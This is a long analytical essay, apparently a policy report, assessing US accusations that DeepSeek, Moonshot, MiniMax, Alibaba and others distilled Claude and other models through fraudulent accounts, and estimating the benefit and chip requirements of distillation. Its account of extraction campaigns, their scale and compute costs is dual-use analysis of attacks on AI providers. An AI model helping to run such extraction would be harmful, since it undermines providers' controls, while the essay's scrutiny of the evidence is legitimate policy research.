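The House Select Committee on China contributed its own survey of the market in resold access, which outsiders can check because the sellers advertise. It found one reseller that promotes distillation as a use for its service and serves Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu. On Taobao, a Chinese shopping site, the top listings for Claude showed 50,000 transactions. Demand in China is clearly large for models that US companies do not sell there. But most people who buy a cheap subscription on Taobao presumably want a chatbot rather than a way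 to copy the model, and a large company may rent access for its programmers. The committee acknowledges in a note that it has not confirmed whether US providers had attributed abuse to each of the services it describes.

The paper's case for linking the traffic to the Chinese state is weaker. It rests on the fact that the resellers' traffic runs over the networks of China Telecom and China Unicom, which must cooperate with the authorities. Those two companies carry so much of China's internet traffic that the same argument would apply to almost any foreign service people use there.

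Later that month, the State Department also accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of copying US models in a cable, TechRadar's *‘Extraction and distillation’* reported. Anthropic had named the same three developers in February. Officials may have confirmed Anthropic's findings, or they may only have relied on them.

### Alibaba and Kimi K3

Anthropic made its next, larger accusation in a letter of 10 June to Senators Tim Scott and Elizabeth Warren. It wrote that operators affiliated with Alibaba and its AI lab, Qwen, had generated more than 28.8 million exchanges through almost 25,000 fraudulent accounts. Euronext's *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities* (2026) gives the dates as 22 April to 5 June and notes that Alibaba did not immediately respond to a request for comment. If Anthropic is right, the campaign began the day before Kratsios issued his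 memo and continued for six weeks after it.

Anthropic's figures average about 26 exchanges per account per day. A busy programmer can easily have that many, so the volume of a single account might not look odd. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running the largest distillation campaign yet against Claude*, the operators concentrated on software engineering and on agentic reasoning, which is a model's ability to plan and carry out a task in many steps. Many honest customers use Claude for both. The case against Alibaba therefore has to rest on what the accounts had in common, which only Anthropic and the cloud companies that serve its models can examine.

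On 16 July Moonshot released Kimi K3, which beat Anthropic's Fable 5 in tests of front-end coding (writing the part of a program that users see), according to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). Six days later Kratsios wrote on X, "We have information that Moonshot AI distilled Anthropic's Fable." He said it had done so to develop K3, and condemned "large-scale, covert industrial distillation", according to Reuters' *China's Moonshot tapped Anthropic's Fable for latest AI model, official says* (2026). In April he had named no company. This time he did, but he again published neither the information nor a figure for the scale of the copying. Park's *White House Alleges Moonshot AI Conducted ‘Covert Industrial Distillation’ of Anthropic’s Fable* (2026) reported that Moonshot had not responded, and that Kratsios had also accused it of using advanced US chips in Thailand to get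 around export controls.

If Moonshot copied Fable 5, it must have done so late in K3's development. Anthropic released Fable 5 in June, less than seven weeks before K3 came out. Moonshot may have had much less time than that to use it, because eWeek's *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of Extracting 28M Claude Responses* (2026) dates a restriction on Fable 5 to 12 June. K3 was also the largest open-weight model in the world, according to SiliconANGLE's *Senior White House official accuses Moonshot AI* (2026), and Moonshot must have begun pre-training a model of that size well before it could use Fable 5.

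China's Ministry of Commerce cited the short interval between US and Chinese releases as a reason to disbelieve the accusations. The interval is a good argument against K3 being simply a copy of Fable, but it does little to rule out the narrower claim that Moonshot used Fable's answers in post-training, a late stage of development that can be done quickly. MiniMax's overnight switch to a new Claude model suggests how fast a developer can react.

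Anthropic's February disclosure makes Kratsios's charge more plausible, because it describes Moonshot doing the same thing to earlier models. It does not confirm the charge, because Anthropic had not yet released Fable in February, though Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* treats the two accusations as the same.

### The joint advisory of September 2026

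On 8 September the National Security Agency (NSA), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the FBI set out the government's case in more detail. *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) names the four developers that Anthropic had accused and adds two more, StepFun and Z.AI. The agencies write that the six have extracted billions of tokens from versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and xAI's Grok since at least late 2024. They also list the models that the developers targeted and many of the skills they wanted. By their account, Moonshot took "significant" data from Fable 5 to train K3 and had earlier used GPT-4o to train K2.

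Some of these details suggest that the agencies used intelligence they had gathered themselves, since OpenAI could hardly tell from its logs that GPT-4o's answers were used to train K2 in particular. But the agencies do not explain how they know. They wrote the advisory to help US companies defend themselves, and much of it lists warning signs and recommended precautions, according to ExecutiveGov. Intelligence agencies seldom reveal their sources in such a document. Readers therefore have to trust the attributions, and a few of the details make that harder.

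The advisory accuses DeepSeek of distilling two US models before they were released. The agencies write that DeepSeek distilled a list of US models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, the general-purpose model on which it built R1. The list includes GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released that September. The agencies themselves date the original R1 to early 2025, long before either release. They may have had later versions in mind, since DeepSeek kept updating its models during 2025, but the claim as written is wrong. It is also one of the few claims in the advisory that an outsider can check.

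The agencies also mix different kinds of conduct. Their list for Moonshot includes GPT-oss-20b, an open-weight model whose answers Moonshot could train on without unauthorised access. They also report that MiniMax used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, for internal software development. This may well have broken Anthropic's rules on who can be a customer, but it is not distillation.

The agencies' boldest claim is that distillation is the core of these developers' strategy, not a supplement to it. They infer this from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns. The scale shows how much the developers took, but not how much other work they did. To support the claim, the agencies would need to estimate how much distilled data contributed to each of the six developers' models, and they do not. They object that DeepSeek's quoted training cost of $5.6 million leaves out the cost of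 data it got by distillation, but they don't put a price on that data either. Stan (2026), in *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*, considers this objection the sharpest passage in the document. Toner told the Senate in April that there was "strong evidence" of distillation by Chinese companies, but she also thought it unlikely to be the sole or even the primary reason that they keep up.

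The agencies are more cautious about the Chinese government, writing that it was "likely" aware of the campaigns. In US intelligence writing, "likely" usually means a probability of 55 to 80%. Knowing about the campaigns also would not mean that the government directed them.

### The Chinese replies and the accusers' interests

China's Ministry of Commerce gave the fullest Chinese reply to the charge about K3 on 27 July, in *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question* (2026). It said that the US accusations lacked evidence and legal backing and amounted to a double standard. After the September advisory, the ministry again called the charge groundless, described distillation as a neutral technique that developers everywhere use to learn from one another, and threatened countermeasures if Washington acted against Chinese companies, according to Chen and Li's *China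 dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (2026) in the state-run *Global Times*.

The ministry is right that US officials have published very little evidence. But its two answers are in tension, since one suggests that nothing happened and the other that whatever happened was normal. Its July statement did not name Moonshot or deny that the company had queried Fable. The ministry objected to the accusation that Chinese developers *rely* on distillation, an objection that could be valid even if they had used it.

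The double-standard charge has more support. The ministry says that many US companies have distilled Chinese models, and at least one case is clear. Thinking Machines, an American startup, used Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 to generate early training data for its Inkling model, according to Fortune's *Moonshot's Kimi K3 pushes Chinese AI into Fable-level territory* (2026). But Kimi K2.5 is open-weight, so Thinking Machines didn't need false accounts to use it. xAI's distillation of OpenAI's models is a closer parallel to the alleged Chinese copying.

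The complaint also covers the US companies' own training on scraped text. Ars Technica's *Attackers prompted Gemini over 100,000 times while trying to clone it* (2026) calls Google's claim of intellectual property theft "somewhat loaded" and observes that a company reporting on threats to its own products tends to cast itself as both victim and hero. The first premise of Gastfriend's argument depends only on whether the copying happened, and none of this is a reason to doubt that it did.

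The public relies heavily on the accusers' word, so their interests matter in judging the evidence. Anthropic accused Alibaba in the run-up to a share listing, and *Anthropic's Alibaba fight raises a trillion-dollar question for IPO* (Osmonbekov, 2026) links the dispute to whether Anthropic can defend its lead. According to Fortune, its rival Moonshot charges $15 for a million tokens of output from K3, while Fable costs $50. Anthropic has also long supported export controls. In the February post that set out its evidence, it argued that distillation at scale requires advanced chips, two months before Gastfriend made the same argument to the White House.

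A company with so much at stake might interpret ambiguous traffic as an attack and overestimate its scale. It is much less likely to have invented the campaigns, because telling future shareholders that competitors can copy its product is unlikely to raise the company's value, and Alibaba has the means to contest a false accusation.

### How far the accusations support one another

| Developer | US companies that accused it | Exchanges with Claude, by Anthropic's count | US officials who accused it |
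|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Anthropic, OpenAI | Over 150,000 | Select Committee; State Department; NSA, CISA and FBI |
| Moonshot AI | Anthropic | Over 3.4 million | Select Committee; State Department; Kratsios; NSA, CISA and FBI |
| MiniMax | Anthropic | Over 13 million | Select Committee; State Department; NSA, CISA and FBI |
| Alibaba | Anthropic | Over 28.8 million | NSA, CISA and FBI |
| StepFun | – | – | NSA, CISA and FBI |
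| Z.AI | – | – | NSA, CISA and FBI |

The evidence against DeepSeek is the best corroborated, because OpenAI and Anthropic each reported its activity on their own systems. However, Anthropic counted far fewer exchanges from DeepSeek than from any other developer it accused. The largest count, 28.8 million exchanges by Alibaba, comes from Anthropic alone. The agencies also accuse Alibaba, but they date its distillation to late 2025, several months before the campaign in Anthropic's letter. Their accusation supports the view that Alibaba distils US models but does not confirm Anthropic's count.

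Some support comes from China. CNAS cites Wang Xiang, a researcher at Fudan University, who said that Chinese AI companies must end their "reliance on shortcuts". It also cites Zhang Chi, a former ByteDance engineer, who appeared to confirm in an interview that the practice is widespread. Neither man has an obvious motive to help Washington's case. But CNAS doesn't report either of them naming a company or a model, and it is cautious about how much they admitted.

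DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax therefore very probably collected Claude's answers in bulk through accounts that Anthropic had not authorised, and Alibaba probably did too. It is a strong inference that they trained models on those answers, because it is hard to see why else they would have wanted so many of that kind. The government has not published its evidence for the use of Fable's answers in K3, the cases against StepFun and Z.AI, or the claim that distillation is the core of Chinese strategy. These allegations may be true, but a company facing sanctions because of them could fairly ask to see the proof. Gastfriend does not need them, because his first premise is only that some leading Chinese developers copied US models at scale, and Anthropic had published a good case against three of them two months before he wrote his letter.

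## How much copying improves a model

Gastfriend's second premise is that copying gives Chinese developers valuable capabilities. A proper test would compare the models they built with the ones they would have built without answers from US models. Nobody outside the companies can make that comparison, so the debate usually starts with how much text the developers copied.

### The volume of copied text

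Anthropic counted exchanges rather than tokens. In the February 2026 Interconnects article *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, Nathan Lambert, who builds open models at the Allen Institute for AI, estimated the token count by assuming 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange. At that rate, Moonshot's 3.4 million exchanges and MiniMax's 13 million would total 164 to 410 billion tokens, which he rounds to 150 to 400 billion.

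CNAS compares the copied text with the data that DeepSeek used for the imitation stage of R1's training. *What went into training DeepSeek R1*, by the research group Epoch AI, had put that data at 6.4 billion tokens, or 800,000 examples of about 8,000 tokens each. CNAS writes that the copied text would exceed R1's dataset "by orders of magnitude" even if the three accused developers had divided it among themselves. An even split would give each developer 8 to 21 times as much text as R1's dataset, which is closer to one order of magnitude. The same arithmetic for each developer, including Alibaba, which Anthropic accused later, shows that the actual split was very uneven.

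| Developer | Exchanges | Tokens, at 10,000–25,000 per exchange | Multiple of R1's 6.4 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 150,000 | 1.5–3.75 billion | 0.2–0.6 |
| Moonshot AI | 3.4 million | 34–85 billion | 5–13 |
| MiniMax | 13 million | 130–325 billion | 20–51 |
| Alibaba | 28.8 million | 288–720 billion | 45–113 |

DeepSeek took less from Claude than the amount in its own dataset, which is the basis for comparison here. Even that may overstate how much it took, because in some requests DeepSeek asked Claude only for grades.

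The comparison is also weak because no one has shown that R1's 6.4 billion tokens came from an American model. By Epoch AI's account, an earlier version of R1 wrote 600,000 of the examples, and the other 200,000 came from V3's post-training data. The figure mainly shows that a good base model can become a competent reasoner with little imitation data. A developer may therefore benefit a lot from a modest amount of copied text and very little from the next hundred billion tokens.

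Lambert calls quantity a crude measure. He thinks the amounts taken by Moonshot and MiniMax could meaningfully improve a model's post-training, because his own team's Olmo 3 used an imitation dataset of 20 billion tokens and could reasonably have used ten times more. But he also reports that answers from a particular teacher model sometimes make a student worse, for reasons that researchers have to work out case by case. IAPS, which wants sanctions on the copiers, accepts this. A copier also needs good prompts. In a later post, *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives*, written after the release of Kimi K3, Lambert says that collecting the prompts is often the hardest part and that the strongest model is often not the best teacher.

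### Experiments with a known teacher

Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) tries to estimate how much copying improves a model. It examines whether developers with a tenth of the computing power of the leading US companies can make up the difference, and treats distillation as their most promising way to do it. Its main evidence is an experiment in which DeepSeek used R1 to train several smaller models from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family. The AIME and MATH tests contain competition mathematics problems, and GPQA Diamond contains graduate-level science questions.

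| Model | Active parameters | AIME | MATH | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1 (teacher) | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Qwen student | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Qwen student | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Qwen student | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Qwen student | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

Epoch AI estimates that the students reached their GPQA scores with several times less pre-training compute than they would otherwise have needed, and their MATH scores with at least a hundred times less. Epoch AI is suspicious of both figures because they differ so much, and the table gives some reason for this. The smallest student keeps 86% of its teacher's score on MATH but only 36% on AIME, which has harder problems, so anyone who judged the copy by MATH alone would greatly overrate it.

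The experiment was also kinder to the students than an American company would be. They learned from R1's full reasoning, which US developers try to hide. (A note in the essay says they saw R1's token probabilities as well, but DeepSeek's paper describes training on written examples only.)

For a broader range of abilities, Epoch AI has only indirect evidence. Olmo 3 beat the best open models of its size with a sixth of the training tokens, but distillation was only one part of its recipe, so sixfold is an upper limit on the saving from distillation. OpenAI's "mini" models are probably several times smaller than the models they were distilled from, yet people comparing answers preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5-mini only about 56% of the time. The mini models do worse on tests that require a lot of factual knowledge. Epoch AI concludes, in what it calls a weak guess, that distillation can reduce the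 compute a developer needs severalfold but probably not tenfold. If the saving were threefold, a developer with a tenth of a rival's compute would perform as if it had about a third.

*The Distillation Game* (2026) ran a more direct test, using the commercial models themselves. It trained a small open model, Llama-3.2-3B, on worked solutions from GPT-5.4 mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview, and compared it with the same model trained only on questions and final answers.

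| Training data | GSM8K (school arithmetic) | MATH |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.8% | 1.0% |
| Questions and answers only | 3.4% | 11.3% |
| Gemini's solutions | 51.8% | 12.1% |
| Claude's solutions | 53.6% | 16.3% |
| GPT's solutions | 54.8% | 14.8% |

On school arithmetic, the worked solutions raised scores by about fifty percentage points. On the harder problems, Claude's solutions added five points over the answers alone, and Gemini's added less than one. Much of the arithmetic gain may come from learning to write out the steps, which the students could also have learned from solutions written by people or by a weaker model. This comparison cannot settle that, because none of its students were trained on such solutions.

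Learning from a teacher model can also make a student model worse. *Different Corpora, Different Skills?* (2026) trained very small models with and without teachers on the same text. On a test of keeping track of objects as they move, the teachers raised the score by 11 points when the text came from the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* and lowered it by 8 points when it came from another standard collection. With more training, both effects almost vanished. These models are far too small to predict what happened to Kimi K3, but the results show that the same teachers can help or hurt depending on the student's other training text.

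### Why copies trail, and how reinforcement learning changes that

Training a student model only to imitate a teacher gives it no incentive to surpass the teacher, because its loss is lowest when it predicts exactly what the teacher would write, mistakes included. In practice the student usually falls short of an exact match, because it sees a limited sample of answers and, if it is smaller, has less capacity to learn from them. Copying also involves a delay, since a copier can't query a model before its release, and the teacher's owner may have a better model by the time the copy is ready. Epoch AI found that from January 2026 the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months. One would expect a gap of about that size from copying, but also from competent developers working independently with less compute.

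Reinforcement learning removes the ceiling, because it rewards the student for being right and not for resembling the teacher. In DeepSeek's version, as Epoch AI describes it, the model attempts each question many times, and each attempt i receives a reward rᵢ, such as 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The developer then scores each attempt against the others:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of r) / (standard deviation of r)

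Training makes attempts with a positive score more likely and those with a negative score less likely. If two attempts out of eight succeed, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.433, so each success scores +1.73 and each failure −0.58. If all eight fail, every attempt equals the average, so the model learns nothing from the question.

Copied answers can be most useful when a model rarely solves a kind of problem. Suppose it succeeds once in a thousand attempts. If it makes 64 attempts at each question, the number Epoch AI assumes for R1, it has a 6% chance of succeeding at least once. If training on some copied solutions raises its success rate to 5%, that chance rises to 96%, and nearly every question becomes useful for training. A small amount of copying can therefore make a great deal of later learning possible. A model that already succeeds occasionally gains much less. For this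 reason, Lambert expects copying to help most when a developer moves into a new field, and gives the example of a physics benchmark on which US models are far ahead.

Developers can also get started without copying. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero, a forerunner of R1, by reinforcement learning alone, with no worked solutions to imitate first. It then cleaned up some of R1-Zero's answers and included them in the starting examples for R1. Beren (2026), in *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be*, cites this as proof that a developer can do without copied reasoning, though less efficiently. Beren works at Zyphra, an AI company that itself trains on other models' outputs. He thinks early success is rarely what holds a developer back, and that the hard parts are building varied practice tasks the model cannot cheat on and checking its answers reliably. Copied solutions provide neither, though copying might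 help with the checking if the developer uses the teacher model as a judge. Lambert thinks such grading is too messy to help much, and that a model like Fable costs too much to use for it.

Too much imitation can lower a model's final performance. *SPEAR* (2026) trained a small Qwen model on mathematics, using part of the data to imitate a teacher model's answers and the rest for reinforcement learning. The final score was highest when about 30% of the data went to imitation, and it declined as that share rose further. The researchers think this is probably because a model trained heavily on the teacher's solutions explores fewer of its own.

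Recent research shows that students can also overtake their teachers through *on-policy distillation*. The student writes its own answer and the teacher's probabilities guide it at each token, so it gets help with the mistakes it actually makes. The simple version often falls short. *Dr. OPD* (2026) found that it left a student well behind a larger teacher, but a refined version took the student past the teacher's average in mathematics. In *Reinforcing What the Student Has Learned* (2026), a student with 8 billion parameters averaged 76.1% on six tests, against 73.8% for its 30-billion-parameter teacher. *Beyond the Teacher* (2026) suggests that students get ahead by correcting their own weaknesses faster than they lose their strengths. On simulated household tasks, two students at their peak solved 57% of the tasks their teachers usually failed, and still solved more than 93% of those the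 teachers usually managed.

This method requires the teacher's probabilities, so someone who copies Claude through an API cannot use it. A Chinese developer can use it with an open-weight model or one of its own, and so might surpass an American teacher after an initial round of copying. Kratsios's concession that copies do not match the original is therefore fair for pure imitation but does not always hold. The day after the White House memo, Lebovic (2026) argued in *Chinese models are sometimes better, even if they're distilled* that the concession was already no longer reliably true, citing the cybersecurity abilities of Z.AI's GLM 5.1.

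### Why the effect on Chinese models is still unknown

To measure how much copying improved a real Chinese model, a researcher would have to train it twice, once with the copied data and once without, and change nothing else. CNAS explains why nobody outside the developer can do this. The researcher would need the developer's base model, its private training data, and the copied answers, the records of which are split among the US companies that served them. DeepSeek has published some of its base models, but not the data. The training runs would also cost hundreds of millions of dollars, and their results might soon be out of date, because using an American model to judge problems that take 10,000 tokens to solve may have a very different effect from using it on problems that take 10 million.

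The developers' own disclosures do little to show how much copying helps. Stanford CRFM's *DeepSeek Transparency Report* gives DeepSeek a score of zero for disclosing how it acquires data. DeepSeek says it trained V3's base model only on ordinary web pages and e-books, with no synthetic data, but this statement doesn't cover post-training, when copied answers would matter most.

Even an insider might struggle to say how much of a model came from a teacher model. Interconnects' *The distillation panic* describes a developer who uses GPT to make examples for a small data-cleaning model, uses that model to prepare a large dataset, and then trains a new model on that dataset. GPT has influenced all of the new model, even though the dataset may not contain any sentences that GPT wrote.

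Benchmark results don't show how much copying improves a model. Chinese models come close to American ones on practical tests of coding and science, but lag on abstract puzzles such as ARC-AGI. Copying would produce this pattern if coding skill is easier to extract than general reasoning, but so would a decision to spend scarce resources on the skills that customers pay for. CNAS concedes that the public evidence cannot distinguish between these explanations.

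### Central or modest

Without a measurement, each side argues from indirect evidence. US intelligence agencies call copying the core of the six developers' strategy. CNAS is more careful and infers the value of copying from the developers' behaviour. It argues that capable companies in a fiercely competitive market put a lot into these campaigns and kept them going, which would be "a remarkable strategic error" if the campaigns were not worthwhile.

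The companies' persistence is a good reason to think the copying was worth more than it cost, but the cost was probably low. Even at the $50 per million tokens that Anthropic charges for Fable's output, 150 to 400 billion tokens would cost between $7.5 million and $20 million. Staff and false accounts would add to that, but the total would still be small compared with a training run costing hundreds of millions. It would make sense for a developer to pay that much for a modest improvement or to save a few months. The persistence therefore shows that copying has some use, but not that the companies depend on it.

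American developers buy expert solutions and practice tasks from specialist firms such as Scale AI and Mechanize. China's equivalent industry is less developed, which suggests to CNAS that Chinese developers get such material by copying. Beren starts from much the same fact, but thinks developers copy because paying experts is slow and expensive, and that China has plenty of experts if it needs them. In either case, copying would keep the industry small because it is a cheap substitute. CNAS and Beren disagree about how quickly China could build the industry if copying were no longer possible, and neither offers an estimate.

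In February, Lambert wrote that copying could help a developer catch up much faster in particular skills, but was not a crucial factor in Chinese post-training overall. His later post goes further, saying that copying is "becoming less impactful" because reinforcement learning now accounts for more of a model's final performance. The published training recipes fit this view. Interconnects lists one imitation stage followed by reinforcement learning for Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, and one followed by three rounds of reinforcement learning for Z.AI's GLM-5. Lambert also thinks Fable 5 came out too late to have had any real influence on Kimi K3, which contradicts the agencies' account. He bases this on the timing and his experience of training models, so the agencies may know something he doesn't.

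Lambert and Beren both use distillation to build models, so they know the technique better than most people who write about it, but they also have reason to fear rules against it. Toner has no such stake, and she told the Senate that several other factors, including real innovation by Chinese engineers, matter at least as much. Just Security's contributor wants to punish the copying but claims only that China's efficiency gains "did not rest on engineering alone", which Lambert could accept.

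On balance, this evidence suggests that copying is useful but replaceable. It probably saves developers time and money, especially in fields where their models can barely begin, which is enough to make Gastfriend's second premise true. But this does not show that Chinese progress would stop without answers from American models. In Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill*, the technology investor Kevin Xu predicts that losing them would be a temporary setback, and would hurt independent developers more than large companies such as ByteDance, which have valuable data of their own. Xu has also suggested that copying may benefit the United States in the long run, because developers who rely on it may never learn the techniques they would need to take the lead, and losing it could force them to learn.

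## Which steps of copying need advanced chips

Gastfriend's claim about chips covers copying as well as training and deploying new models. A copier has to query the teacher model, clean the answers, pre-train a student model, train it to imitate the answers, improve it with reinforcement learning and serve it to users. These steps require vastly different amounts of computing, some of which runs on chips other than the copier's.

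An invented example gives a sense of the sizes. Suppose the student has 32 billion active parameters (the ones it uses for each token, often a small part of the total) and learns from 200 billion copied tokens. On the estimates drawn from Anthropic's counts, MiniMax took roughly that much text and Moonshot took less than half of it. Engineers estimate the work of training with a simple rule, in which N is the number of active parameters and D the number of tokens:

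operations ≈ 6 × N × D

For each token, the model performs about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition, to make its prediction. Working out how to correct the parameters takes about four more per parameter. A model that only reads or writes text skips the correction, so it performs about 2 × N × D operations, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens.

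Nvidia rates the H200 at about 989 trillion operations a second on the 16-bit numbers common in training. Its advertised figure is twice as high, but applies only to models in which half the parameters are zero in a regular pattern. In practice, every chip averages less than its rated speed because it spends part of its time waiting for data from its memory or from other chips. At 40% of the rating, a reasonable assumption for training, one H200 performs about 1.4 × 10¹⁸ operations an hour.

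### Querying the teacher and cleaning its answers

The teacher model runs on the provider's hardware, so the copier only has to send text and store the answers. Anthropic's largest count, the 28.8 million exchanges it attributes to Alibaba, averages about seven exchanges a second over the campaign's 45 days, which an ordinary server without an AI chip can handle. At about four bytes per token, 200 billion tokens take up less than a terabyte and would fit on one consumer disk. A copier who wants to record the teacher writing and testing software also has to run that software, which ordinary processors can do.

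Answering the queries in a distillation campaign does take advanced chips, but those chips belong to the provider or its cloud company, so an export ban would not affect them. Some press accounts give a different impression, such as Defense One's statement that hardware like the H200 underpins "the large-scale querying required for distillation campaigns". Anthropic had made a similar claim in February, that "executing this extraction at scale requires access to advanced chips", but did not explain why. The IAPS memo of March repeats the claim, citing Anthropic.

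Anthropic may have meant that a developer with few chips won't collect another hundred billion tokens because it has little use for them. That is plausible, but it is a claim about training. The technology analyst Ben Thompson goes to the other extreme in a July passage that Willison (2026) quotes, calling distillation "literally just querying the API". This describes the extraction well enough, but it leaves out the step of training a model on the answers.

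Copying saves the developer a good deal of computing because the provider generates the text. If the developer had to generate the 200 billion tokens with its own model, also with 32 billion active parameters, the job would take about 36,000 H200-hours. This estimate assumes that the chips run at 10% of their rated speed, which is fairer than 40% because they are much less efficient at generating text than at training on it. A larger and better teacher would take several times longer. Lambert's experience at the Allen Institute suggests that the computing needed can be much higher. He writes in Interconnects that his team used millions of GPU-hours on a government supercomputer, along with donated cloud credits, to make synthetic data for Olmo 3, and had nowhere near that much computing capacity of its own.

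The copier can clean the data itself or have the teacher model do it. Ordinary processors can remove exact duplicates, but finding subtle mistakes takes a model that reads the text. A judge model with 32 billion active parameters would need about 9,000 H200-hours to read all 200 billion tokens once, and a smaller one would need less. Lambert says that most distillation is roughly like giving this work to the teacher, in that a model works through a great deal of existing text to produce a small amount of good training data. A small cleaned dataset may therefore have taken a lot of American computing to produce.

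### Pre-training and imitation

Pre-training takes far more data than anyone has copied. Pre-training the example student model on 15 trillion tokens takes about 2.9 × 10²⁴ operations, or 2 million H200-hours. A thousand H200s would take 84 days.

DeepSeek-V3 suggests that this is slightly optimistic. It has 37 billion active parameters and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, so it is close to the example in size. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) predicted from general formulas that training V3 would take about 2.5 million GPU-hours. DeepSeek reported 2.8 million, which would take a thousand chips 117 days. DeepSeek used the H800, a version of Nvidia's H100 made for the Chinese market, with slower links between chips. The H800, H100 and H200 all have about the same arithmetic speed at this precision.

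Copied text does little to shorten pre-training directly, since 200 billion copied tokens are only 1.3% of a 15-trillion-token pre-training run. A copier can skip this step by starting from an open-weight model that someone else has pre-trained, as DeepSeek did when it taught Alibaba's Qwen models to imitate its R1 model. But the leading Chinese developers want larger and better models than those they can download, so they mostly pre-train their own.

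Imitation training, the step most people mean by "distillation", takes little compute. Training the student on the copied tokens once takes 6 × 32 billion × 200 billion operations, or about 3.8 × 10²². That is roughly 27,000 H200-hours, or a little over a day on a thousand chips. Pre-training takes 75 times as much compute.

Olmo 3, which also has a 32-billion-parameter version, provides a check on this figure too. *Olmo 3* (2025) describes imitation runs that each used 256 GPUs for 36 hours, or 9,216 GPU-hours. Lambert puts the dataset at 20 billion tokens, for which the rule gives only 2,700 GPU-hours. The team may have gone through the data more than once, and long worked solutions are hard to process efficiently. If the example exceeded the rule's estimate by the same factor, imitation would take about 90,000 GPU-hours instead of 27,000, still less than a twentieth of the GPU-hours needed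 for pre-training.

A copier also needs more than one training run. The Olmo team ran four in parallel to find the best learning rate, a setting that controls how far each training step moves the parameters. A copier also has to find out which copied answers help, which Lambert calls "fundamentally a research problem". Epoch AI reports that MiniMax and Z.AI use much more computing power for experiments than for their final training runs. A chip shortage would limit how many mixtures of copied data a developer could test. But even ten full-size attempts to imitate a model would take 270,000 H200-hours on the original estimate, less than a seventh of one pre-training run.

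A developer could therefore do this work on a fairly small cluster. According to KIberblick's *GLM-5.5 und Kimi K4 kommen wohl später* (2026), a German news article, a US rule of November 2026 requires a licence to send chips to a data centre abroad if the centre gives companies from China and other embargoed countries more computing power than about 750 H100s. At 40% of their rated speed, 750 H100s could complete the imitation run in a day and a half and the pre-training in less than four months. A limit of that size does not prevent someone from copying Claude into a medium-sized model, though it matters much more for a very large one. With ten times as many active parameters and the same data, imitation would take 15 days on those chips and pre-training about three years.

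### Reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, a student model has to learn from its own attempts. Each update changes the model, and it has to learn from the mistakes it makes now, so the developer must keep generating new attempts. *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026) notes that pre-training and imitation do not require this repeated generation, since both use a fixed body of text. Developers can use attempts that are a few updates old, but they cannot use a store of Claude's answers instead. Lambert draws the same conclusion about copying, and adds that generation accounts for most of the computing in reinforcement learning.

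Suppose the example student makes 64 attempts at each of 200,000 problems and writes 10,000 tokens per attempt, for a total of 128 billion tokens. Generating them at 10% of the rated speed takes about 23,000 H200-hours, and training on them at 40% takes another 17,000. The total of 40,000 H200-hours is about 1.5 times what the imitation run takes. If the problems were long programming tasks that took 100,000 tokens per attempt, the total would be 400,000 H200-hours.

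Published figures suggest that real runs are at least this large. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) reports that DeepSeek used 100,000 H800-hours of reinforcement learning for R1-Zero, or 3.75% of the computing it had used for pre-training. A single run in the study itself took 100,000 hours on Nvidia's much faster GB200 chips, and the whole project took more than 400,000. According to the paper, the computing used for reinforcement learning has grown massively.

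Two smaller projects have published how much computing they used for both kinds of post-training. *Glasseek* (2026) describes a 9-billion-parameter model trained to search for information. Imitation took about 240 GPU-hours and reinforcement learning took 1,536, more than six times as much. For *CantoneseLLM v2* (2026), reinforcement learning took 1,697 GPU-hours, against 327 for all the other training stages combined. Failed attempts brought the figure to 2,472. Both teams started from existing models, as a copier who downloads an open-weight model would, and so avoided full pre-training. Most of their computing still went to reinforcement learning, which a teacher's answers cannot replace.

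Reinforcement learning also needs fast memory. For each token a model writes, the chip has to fetch the model's parameters and its record of the text so far from memory. *SortedRL* (2026) finds that memory speed usually limits generation more than arithmetic speed does, and that generation can use 70% of the computing when answers run to 16,000 tokens. Uneven answer lengths slow generation further. The larger CantoneseLLM model's attempts averaged about 3,700 tokens, but a few ran to the limit of 16,384 and kept the rest of the system waiting. Generation took 87% of the time. A chip with modest arithmetic speed and fast memory, like the H20 that ARI wanted to keep out of China in 2025, is therefore more useful for reinforcement learning than its arithmetic rating suggests.

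A copier can still get some help with reinforcement learning from the model it copies. Anthropic says one aim of the copying was to have Claude produce the tens of thousands of distinct tasks that reinforcement learning needs, and that DeepSeek used Claude to grade answers. Xiaomi's researchers report in *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) that grading took 12.7% of the cost of reinforcement learning for their larger model, while generating attempts took 43.8% and training on them 43.5%. A copier with the same division of costs would save about an eighth of its computing for reinforcement learning by having an American model do all the grading. It would save almost nothing on problems with a checkable answer, because grading them takes so little time. CantoneseLLM's developers measured 0.003 hours of grading across 150 training steps. Lambert doubts that DeepSeek used Claude's grades in a live training run,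 because DeepSeek's access to Claude was spread over so many accounts.

### Serving users

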